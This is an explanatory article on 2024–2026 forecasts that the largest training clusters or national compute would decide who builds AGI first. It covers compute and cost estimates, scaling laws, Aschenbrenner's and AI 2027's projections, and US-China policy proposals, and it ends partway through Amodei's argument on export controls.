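# Forecasts that the largest training clusters would decide the race to AGI

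## Training clusters, training runs and what it means to lead in compute

Training a large AI model is a long calculation that thousands of specialized chips carry out together. The chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it predicts its training data well. "Compute" means both this calculation and the capacity to do it. Epoch AI, a research institute that reconstructs such figures from company disclosures, permits and satellite images, estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In 2024 and 2025, several prominent forecasters expected these clusters of chips to keep growing until a single one cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and later a trillion. They also expected compute to do much to determine who would first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an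 AI that can do the intellectual work people do.

"The most compute" can refer to the computing power at one site, the total a company owns or rents, or the amount used in a single training run. At the end of 2025, a different company probably led on each measure.

### Chips, power, buildings and money

A training cluster is a set of AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, networked so that they can work on one training run. Engineers mount the chips close together in racks so that data moves between them quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Nvidia's standard rack as a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air can't remove such concentrated heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to large chillers or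 cooling towers outdoors.

People usually give the size of these facilities in watts, which can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is what the site can supply to its computing hardware. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses, and is roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times as high at peak. Watts are only a proxy for computing capacity, because chips differ in how much work they do per watt. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI therefore also converts every chip into H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

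Epoch AI (2025) put the typical capital cost at $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power in November 2025. The newer figure, in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center estimates, has hardly changed, at about $30 billion. This is equivalent to $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. IT power is about 14% higher than server power, so that figure is equivalent to a little under $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

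*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (Investing.com, 2025) reports two other cost estimates, $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure probably reflected future generations of chips. Any conversion between dollars and gigawatts is therefore rough. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, $100 billion buys a little over 3 gigawatts and a trillion dollars buys about 33. Epoch puts 30 gigawatts at around 5% of US power generation, so a trillion-dollar cluster would need roughly that share.

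At Stargate Abilene, in Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI lists the site at 824 megawatts of IT power, about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and $31.2 billion of capital cost, or roughly $31,000 per H100-equivalent including the building. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on a cluster of 25,000 older Nvidia chips. Abilene has more than 250 times the computing power of that cluster.

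### The largest site, the fleet and the largest run

Forecasts about "the largest cluster" often slide between a site, a fleet and a run.

The ranking of the largest sites depends on whether they are compared by power or by computing capacity. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, the top entry is a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. It has about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, compared with 946 for Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). By computing capacity, Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 ahead of New Carlisle, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents to 818,000, and Abilene between them. The gap in power between the top two is too small to mean much, since about one in five of Epoch's power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

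A site also differs from a training cluster. Epoch counts buildings as one data center if they stand near each other (within about 10 kilometers) and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network joins them. A cluster can be smaller than a site, because operators can split a site among several customers or run many jobs on it at once. It can also be larger, if a developer links several locations for a single run. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, expects the largest clusters of 2030 to spread over multiple data centers. In late 2025, Epoch guessed that single-site training would remain the norm for another two years because the sites were growing fast enough to hold the runs, but it was far from sure. The largest site is therefore a fair guide to how big a run could be, though a run across several sites could be larger.

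A developer's fleet is all the chips it owns or rents, whether for research, training or serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The ranges are wide (1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind), so OpenAI's fleet was probably, but not certainly, larger than DeepMind's. According to Epoch AI's records, the largest single site in the world at the time was New Carlisle, which Anthropic was using and which had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's fleet was nearly four times the size of that site, and Anthropic's was two and a half times its size.

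The company that owns AI chips is also not always the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly five million H100-equivalents, but much of that went to cloud customers and to internal uses such as recommending content. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives slightly under half as its best guess for DeepMind's share. The same article reports that in 2026 xAI agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, once the largest AI site in the world, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Ranking labs by the clusters they built would therefore have credited that compute to the wrong company.

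A training run is the computation that produces one model, and its unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation. A common approximation for language models, which Ho and colleagues (2024) use in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The largest run that Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, some 80 times more, on around 100,000 H100-equivalents. "Knows of" matters here, as developers now publish little about their runs.

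The final training run is also only part of developing a model. Developers first run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. So a developer with ten times a rival's compute need not be doing training runs ten times as large. It may be running more experiments or serving more customers.

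### What a cluster costs and what a run costs

The capital cost of a cluster is the price of building it. The cost of a run is the price of using it for a while. Denain and Wu turn one into dollars this way:

$$\text{cost of run} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s per chip} \times u \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

The factor $u$ is utilization, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, and the 3600 converts seconds into hours. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP on H100s, which have a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, takes about 112 million chip-hours at 25% utilization. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $225 million. Both the utilization and the rent are within the ranges Denain and Wu use.

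That run would occupy all of the original Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025, for a little over three weeks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the machine's hardware cost $7 billion, and the run would cost about 3% of that.

Even at gigawatt scale, a training run can cost far less than the cluster it runs on. Epoch AI estimates that a typical site with a gigawatt of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, maintenance and other costs, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The estimate rises to $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Using the whole site for one three-month training run would therefore cost around $2 billion, compared with $38 billion to build it. A forecast of a $100 billion cluster can come true without any model costing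 close to $100 billion to train.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

Developers pay for larger runs because of a regularity that Kaplan and colleagues (2020) set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. As they increased a language model's parameters, data and compute, its loss fell along a smooth and predictable curve. Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a simple version:

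$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L(C)$ is the loss after training with compute $C$. The constant $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that more compute cannot lower, and researchers fit $A$ and $\alpha$ to experiments. In language models $\alpha$ is usually small. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, for example, multiplying the compute by ten removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and doubling the compute removes about 3%.

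When progress comes from scale alone, each further step of the same proportion takes ten times as much compute as the last. A developer's lead depends on the ratio of its compute to its rival's, so an extra 50,000 chips is a huge lead over a developer with 10,000 and almost nothing over one with a million.

The curve holds only if parameters and data grow together, because a small model can't absorb a vast dataset and a vast model learns too little from a small one. It is also less firmly established than the word "law" suggests. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts scaling laws with physical laws, which have centuries of precise experiments behind them, and warns that the exponents are not necessarily universal. The formula also predicts only loss, so the claim that a model with lower loss will write better software or do better research needs separate evidence.

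A model's capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a method gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers keep finding methods that get the same result with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a developer uses 10 times the compute of an earlier run, with methods 3 times as efficient, its effective compute is 30 times as large. The new model should be about as good as one trained with the earlier methods on 30 times as many chips, or for 30 times as long.

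The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between rivals. Suppose one developer trains with ten times another's compute, but the smaller developer's methods are three times as efficient. The larger developer's lead in effective compute is a little over threefold. If it learns the better methods, its lead returns to tenfold, so the size of a lead depends partly on whether ideas spread and in which direction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after Grok 4, achieved similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute.

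Multiplying the two factors is a simplification, because some improvements are worth more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to two such improvements, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, some of the progress credited to better algorithms is really due to having a lot of compute. This would support the forecasts that favored large clusters, though the estimate relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments and mainly covers 2017 to 2023.

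### The steps from a large cluster to AGI

For the largest training cluster to decide who gets to AGI first, five things have to happen:

1. Companies or governments build clusters of roughly the forecast size, at roughly the forecast time.
2. Developers use them for larger training runs, and not just for more experiments or more customers. OpenAI used to scale up training compute by around 100 times with each numbered generation of GPT, and Epoch AI treats GPT-5 as an exception to that pattern.
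3. The larger runs give better models than rivals can get from smaller runs and better methods.
4. The lead lasts. Rivals can close it by building clusters of their own, by finding or copying efficient methods, or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the spending at the frontier goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer may be able to reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost.
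5. The lead lasts until someone reaches AGI.

If a forecaster gave each of these an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all of them holding would be about 33%. The last two also depend on when AGI arrives. If it is a year away, a lead of a few months at the right moment might be enough, but if it is fifteen years away, today's clusters will have been scrapped by then.

The forecast is hard to grade because AGI has no agreed definition. Some people mean a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Others mean one that matches skilled people at every mental task, including learning an unfamiliar job from scratch. A developer could meet the first standard years before the second, and a different developer could be the first to meet the second. Most people agree that nobody has reached AGI yet, so there is no record of who wins. Readers can already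 check forecasts against records of building schedules, the size of training runs, the quality of models and the length of leads. However, a developer that was ahead in 2025 and behind in 2026 could still win the race.

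## The case that the largest training cluster would win

The simplest argument for betting on the developer with the largest cluster starts from the scaling laws. If each step forward takes about ten times as much compute as the last, a developer can keep advancing only if it can pay for that compute. It may easily learn its rivals' methods, because researchers change jobs, publish papers and talk, but a gigawatt of power and the chips to use it are much harder to get. Hardware therefore matters more to the race as ideas spread more freely.

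In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on where AI was heading. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that until about 2022 developers had worked from much the same published methods, and the quality of their models had depended mostly on how much money they had raised and how big their clusters were.

The argument gets stronger if AI systems start to do AI research. A developer with more chips could then run more AI researchers and more of their experiments, so it could use its compute to improve algorithms as well as train larger models. AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, relies on this mechanism. By September 2027, its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about 50 times human speed.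 Algorithmic progress becomes only about 50 times faster, because the company doesn't have enough chips for the experiments.

### A cluster ten times larger every two years

The best-known forecast of cluster growth is another chapter of Aschenbrenner's series, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. He observed that the compute used to train leading AI systems had grown by a factor of about 3.2 a year, or about ten every two years. He extended this trend from the cluster that trained GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022.

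| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Roughly the same power as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 10× | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 100× | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 1,000× | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium-sized US state |
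| 2030 | 10,000× | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

For the first row, Aschenbrenner used public estimates that GPT-4's cluster had about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, equivalent to around 10,000 H100s. He assumed $25,000 per H100 and doubled it to cover networking, cooling, power and buildings. He allowed one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent. He counted the price of the whole cluster rather than a few months' rent because, he argued, nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for only three months, and a developer also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models.

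Costs rise more slowly than chip numbers in the table because he expected computing to get cheaper. At the 2022 price, 100 million H100-equivalents would cost $5 trillion. If a dollar buys 35% more computing each year, as he assumed, the cost would fall to about $830 billion after six years or $450 billion after eight. He called the figures back-of-the-envelope calculations, and "a trillion dollars" is a round number. It also doesn't match the 100 gigawatts in the 2030 row, because at Epoch AI's current prices a trillion-dollar cluster could be built by 2030 with only a third of that power.

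Aschenbrenner expected total investment in AI to double every year, a slower rate than he expected for the largest cluster. The last column below compares the chips needed with the 2024 output of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips.

| Year | World AI investment per year | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
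|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

Together, the two tables imply that AI becomes much more concentrated. A cluster of 100,000 chips equaled 1–2% of the AI chips shipped in 2024. By 2030 a single cluster would need 100 million, out of perhaps several hundred million shipped that year. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster's share to grow, for instance because the field might narrow to a few labs. If many companies kept buying chips instead, total investment could match his forecast while the largest cluster fell well short.

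He expected revenue to pay for all this. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. If the doubling continued, he wrote, a big technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026. For scale, a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers would bring in about $140 billion a year if each spent an extra $100 a month. There is a gap in this argument, since it uses OpenAI's trend to predict the revenue of a company like Google or Microsoft. More broadly, he argued that each tenfold increase in investment had so far paid for itself, and that investors would keep funding the next one as long as it did. Annual investment of $1 trillion, which he thought possible by 2027, would be about 3% of US GDP. The Manhattan and Apollo programs peaked at 0.4%, but British railway investment in the 1840s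 added up to around 40% of a year's GDP.

Power worried him more than money or chips. US electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, there was little spare capacity, and a large nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. Running a 100-gigawatt cluster for a year would take 876 of the roughly 4,250 terawatt-hours that the US generates annually. He proposed using natural gas, and calculated that around 1,200 new wells could fuel the cluster, that 40 drilling rigs could build up the production in under a year, and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion. He blamed most of the difficulty on permitting rules, utility regulation and climate commitments. He also pointed out that the power would be much easier to find if developers could spread a training run over a hundred locations, in which case the largest single site would matter much less.

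He thought chips were a smaller problem, because AI used less than a tenth of TSMC's leading-edge output. In the near term he expected shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that connects chips to their memory. By 2030 TSMC would need dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each.

### Where Aschenbrenner thought algorithms mattered more

Aschenbrenner thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster of about $100 billion, or less, would be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster he described was for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turned out harder than he expected. His schedule put a $100 billion cluster between 2026 and 2028, and several companies might have giant clusters by then. If three companies have enough compute for AGI, having the most is an advantage but may not decide the race.

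Aschenbrenner also gave algorithms at least as much credit as hardware. In another chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, the same rate as compute. He thought this, together with what he called "unhobbling", might account for a majority of the gains. Unhobbling meant changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step or using tools. METR, an organization that tests AI models, had found that the base version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of its tasks for AI agents. The first released version, which had received further training, succeeded on 20%, and better training and tools later raised the figure to nearly 40%. All three results came from the same base model, so a larger cluster doesn't explain the improvement.

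He was less certain than his schedule suggested. He thought a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars was very likely by the end of 2027, but one costing over $100 billion was only plausible. He took seriously the possibility that developers would run out of useful internet text, in which case larger training runs might stop producing better models. He guessed that developers would find a way around this, but a frontier lab could get stuck while another lab found a method that worked.

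The most important qualification is in the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where Aschenbrenner wrote that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He projected that the largest cluster would grow tenfold every two years, so a tenfold algorithmic lead would make up for being two years behind in hardware, and a hundredfold lead would make up for four. He expected leading labs to stop publishing, their methods to diverge, and a few American labs to pull far ahead of everyone else.

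That differs greatly from the claim that the largest cluster wins, but the two are more compatible than they seem. Aschenbrenner thought the labs guarded their secrets so badly that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Leaked methods would give nobody a lead, so compute would again be one of the main things left to compete on. This is part of why he cared so much about how fast each country could build. But if the labs kept their secrets, a developer with a smaller cluster could win.

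Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in the subject. He had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out. The article also described his belief that AGI would grow out of existing language models as a minority view in the industry. Neither point shows that his trendlines were wrong, but his forecast does depend on today's kind of model being able to reach AGI.

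### What Amodei, Microsoft, OpenAI and Musk expected to buy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected costs to rise at least as fast. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*, he told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2024 that current models cost around $100 million to train, that those in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that he expected costs of $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026. In another interview, covered in Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, he raised the top of the range to $100 billion by perhaps 2027. He saw a good chance that such models would be better than most humans at most things if algorithms and chips also kept improving.

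He later gave the podcaster Lex Fridman a year-by-year version, which the trade publication DCD reported. He said most leading companies were operating at a scale of roughly $1 billion, give or take a factor of three, and would reach a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. By 2027 they would probably aim to build $100 billion clusters, and he thought this would happen.

Amodei sometimes gave the cost of training a model and sometimes the cost of building a cluster. At Epoch AI's prices, a three-month training run on an entire $100 billion cluster would cost only about $5 billion. His 2027 forecast is therefore ambitious but imaginable if he meant the cost of building a cluster, and extraordinary if he meant the cost of training a single model.

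Companies were already planning to spend some of these sums. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) relayed a report by The Information that the two companies were planning a project that would cost up to $100 billion and include a supercomputer called Stargate, due to launch in 2028. Quartz added that Stargate would have millions of AI chips and be the largest of five installations, and that the project would cost about 100 times as much as some of the largest existing data centers. Aschenbrenner cited this plan as a sign that his forecast was on course.

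The Information's report relied on unnamed sources and was at best a sign of intent. In a document for the White House, OpenAI also argued for a five-gigawatt data center with about two million chips, but an OpenAI source told DCD that the figure was only illustrative. Microsoft disputed a report that it was considering building that facility. DCD also noted that OpenAI and Google had found signs that simply adding compute and data might be reaching its limits, which could affect plans for ever larger clusters.

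Elon Musk wanted to buy 300,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Each does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so the order would equal about 750,000 H100s, not far below the million that Aschenbrenner projected for 2026. At the quoted price of $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, it would cost $9–12 billion, not including buildings or power.

### AI 2027 and the leader's share of the world's compute

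AI 2027's compute model is more detailed and covers developers' whole fleets. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that the world had 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027. He expected the total to grow by a factor of about 2.25 each year, because chips would become about 1.35 times as efficient and factories would produce about 1.65 times as many, with packaging and memory as the bottlenecks.

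The leading company's compute would grow faster, at 3.4 times a year, because its share of the total would also rise. Dean used OpenAI as the leader for illustration. The shares below count only compute used for work toward AGI, so they leave out, for example, the chips Google and Meta use to recommend content.

| Developer | Share of world AI compute, end of 2024 | Forecast share, end of 2027 | OpenAI's forecast lead in 2027 |
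|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | – |
| Google | 6% | 16% | 1.25× |
| xAI | 2% | 12% | 1.7× |
| China, all developers | 2–3% | 12% | 1.7× |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 1.8× |
| Meta | 4% | 6% | 3.3× |

These leads are surprisingly small for a scenario in which one company pulls far ahead. When the leader's compute grows 3.4 times a year, a lead of 1.25 times equals about two months of growth, and a lead of 1.8 times equals about six. OpenBrain's rivals in AI 2027 are three to nine months behind. Compute could explain much of that gap for a developer of Anthropic's size, but not for one of Google's. In the scenario, the rest of the gap comes from OpenBrain using AI to speed up research earlier and better than its rivals do. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress before this speedup to algorithms.

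The largest training run also becomes less important as the story goes on. Dean expected runs of $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by February 2026 and $2 \times 10^{28}$ by March 2027, about 8 and 40 times the size of Grok 4's. But he expected training to fall from 40% of the leader's compute in 2024 to 20% in late 2027, while research experiments rose from 4% to 35%. He called this breakdown a best guess, and was more confident in his forecasts of chip production and of who would use the chips. In this forecast, a lead in compute helps mainly by speeding up research, so a rival could build a larger single cluster and still lose.

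That is almost what happens to China in the scenario. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent, and sends most new chips to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant. The zone has enough power for what would be the largest centralized cluster in the world. Even so, by August 2027 China has 10% of the world's compute, while OpenBrain has 20% and all US companies together have 70%. DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. It is only two months behind because it stole one of OpenBrain's models.

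Dean's expectations for the leader were close to what OpenAI later planned. He projected compute spending of $40 billion in 2026 and about 10 gigawatts of power by December 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for 2027. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025.

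### Who claimed that size would decide the winner

Kokotajlo came closest to claiming that the developer with the largest single cluster was bound to reach AGI first, but none of these forecasters went that far. In a comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, he wrote that AI had strong returns to scale and that winner-take-all dynamics would intensify once AI began to speed up its own development. He expected small outfits to find it very hard to compete with giant data centers and training runs. But in the group's wargames, he wrote, the leading company usually has a handful of others close behind. In his view, scale narrows the field to a few large companies but doesn't reliably determine which of them wins. AI 2027 makes a firmer claim about countries, attributing China's lag mainly to a shortage of compute.

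Aschenbrenner described the race to AGI as partly a race to mobilize American industry, and he thought having the most compute would probably still matter after someone built AGI. He thought winning the race itself would require a huge cluster, but that secret algorithms might decide it. Amodei forecast what all the leading companies would spend and what their models might then be able to do. In the remarks above, he didn't say that the biggest spender would win.

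Microsoft and OpenAI's plan and Musk's order are evidence only that the companies wanted a lot of chips. A company could place such an order because it thought size would decide everything, because it had many customers to serve, or because it was afraid of falling behind.

### Claims that can be checked without waiting for AGI

On Aschenbrenner's trend, training clusters grow about threefold each year, so a cluster a third of the forecast size is about a year late. The table uses this as a rough standard for what counts as a miss.

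| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest cluster has about 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW in 2026, then ten times as much in 2028 and a hundred times as much in 2030 (Aschenbrenner) | Working clusters of that size in those years | The largest cluster is under a third of the forecast size, or companies announce sites and don't build them |
| Companies are building $100 billion clusters by 2027 or 2028 (Amodei; the reported Microsoft and OpenAI plan) | Funding and construction for one cluster at that cost | The money goes to many separate sites that never work on the same run |
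| Training a leading model costs $5–10 billion in 2025–2026 (Amodei) | Final training runs in that range | Clusters grow, but runs still cost hundreds of millions |
| The largest run reaches 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027 (Dean) | Disclosures or independent estimates near those figures | The largest runs are under a third of those sizes, with the extra chips going to experiments and customers |
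| A big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026 (Aschenbrenner) | Company accounts that separate AI revenue | Much lower AI revenue, or investment that grows without it |
| Power limits growth more than chips do (Aschenbrenner) | Finished chips wait for electricity | Powered sites wait for chips, memory or financing |
| The leader has 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027 (Dean) | Estimates of developers' fleets, such as Epoch AI's, with the whole uncertainty range near that share | The leader stays at 5–10%, or the world total falls far short of 100 million H100-equivalents |
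| More compute gives better models (the scaling argument) | The developers with the largest runs also have the best models at the time | Developers with much smaller runs match or beat them |
| Secret methods put a few American labs far ahead (Aschenbrenner) | The gap between those labs and other developers widens, including for open-weight models | Others keep matching the best models within months |
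| Small developers can't keep up (Kokotajlo) | Only developers with giant data centers stay near the frontier | Developers with small budgets stay there without copying larger rivals |
| China lags mainly because it lacks compute (AI 2027) | Chinese developers fall further behind as the compute gap grows, and catch up when they get more chips | They keep pace with far less compute, or stay behind after getting more |

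## The case that national compute would decide between the United States and China

A country can have far more compute than its rival even if none of its companies has far more than theirs. Companies like OpenAI and Google compete for chips and don't pool them, but a government could combine their clusters or stop another country from buying chips. The forecasters who saw the race in national terms agreed that compute would matter enormously, but disagreed about whether electricity or chips would run short. An electricity shortage would favor China, which builds power plants much faster, while a chip shortage would favor the United States, because it and its allies make the best chips.

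### How China could catch up by building faster

Aschenbrenner expected power and construction to limit compute. In *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that Chinese models in mid-2024 were at best as good as those of second-tier American labs. But he compared China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

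He thought China's own chips might be good enough. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make chips with a 7-nanometer process, the same generation used for the Nvidia A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as an A100, while an H100 was roughly three times as good and cost $20,000–25,000. China would therefore pay two to three times as much for the same computing power.

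Aschenbrenner argued that China could absorb higher manufacturing costs. Making a chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20% of what Nvidia charges for it, and chips are 50–60% of the cost of a data center. Tripling that manufacturing cost would raise the cost of the whole data center by at most about a quarter. He was much less sure that SMIC could make enough chips, and called this a critical open question.

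He thought China could pull ahead on power. In a decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the entire United States has, so he found it quite plausible that it would outbuild the United States on 100-gigawatt clusters.

America's main protection was its better methods, but Aschenbrenner expected China to steal them. One counterargument is that large training runs also depend on unwritten know-how. He replied that Chinese engineers already had it, and that someone could explain the most valuable ideas in a one-hour call. China could also steal a finished model and skip the training. Even then, it would need chips to run copies of it, as the fictional Chinese company DeepCent does in AI 2027.

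He wanted the United States to be two years ahead rather than two months. He argued that a two-month lead would be too short for the country to slow down and check that its AI systems were safe.

### A government project by 2027 or 2028

Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development. The opening summary of his chapter *IV. The Project* gives the date as 2027 or 2028, and a later passage gives late 2026, 2027 or 2028. Both ranges end in 2028, so the end of that year is a fair deadline for the prediction.

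He thought the government might nationalize the labs outright, but he expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that private companies couldn't protect their models from Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what might be the most powerful weapon in the world.

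The date depended on several of his other forecasts, including the one for AI revenue. He also expected AI agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028. He thought Washington would become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system helped novices make bioweapons or hacked critical infrastructure on its own. If these things happened late, the project would probably be late too.

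A national project that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak would cost about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares this with Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture, which already had commitments of roughly that much per year. The argument for a government project therefore rests more on security and control than on a shortage of private money.

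Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for a similar project. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. AI, cloud and data-center companies would get multiyear government contracts, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

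The recommendation has no budget, cluster size or deadline. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as people in every area of thinking, but adds that AGI would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, a much higher standard. The commissioners found that the United States already led in total compute, so they were asking Congress to protect a lead. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, made a similar proposal in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, which called for AGI "moonshot" programs modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project.

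In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), of the company Gladstone AI, examined how a national project to build superintelligence could work. They interviewed over 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that the United States had no lead until it secured them. They thought China might let an American lab get close to superintelligence, copy its work, sabotage the lab and then finish building the system in China. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, so outsiders can't easily check it.

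Harris and Harris thought the United States might have to start building a secure gigawatt-scale data center within months. But American data centers use many Chinese components that could contain backdoors for surveillance or sabotage, and replacing the suppliers would take years. If Harris and Harris are right, the United States could build the world's largest cluster and still give China access to it.

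### Amodei's case for keeping chips from China

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, asks which hard step in building AGI the United States could stop China from repeating. Software that helps a model reason and use tools is a poor candidate because a few engineers can build it in months. Supporters of export controls think the hard step is getting enough chips. The Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* starts by proposing a new agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions.

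Dario Amodei set out the argument in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at a lower cost. This seemed to suggest that limiting China's chips hadn't worked. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that the limits now mattered even more. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Larger training runs give better models. As an illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.
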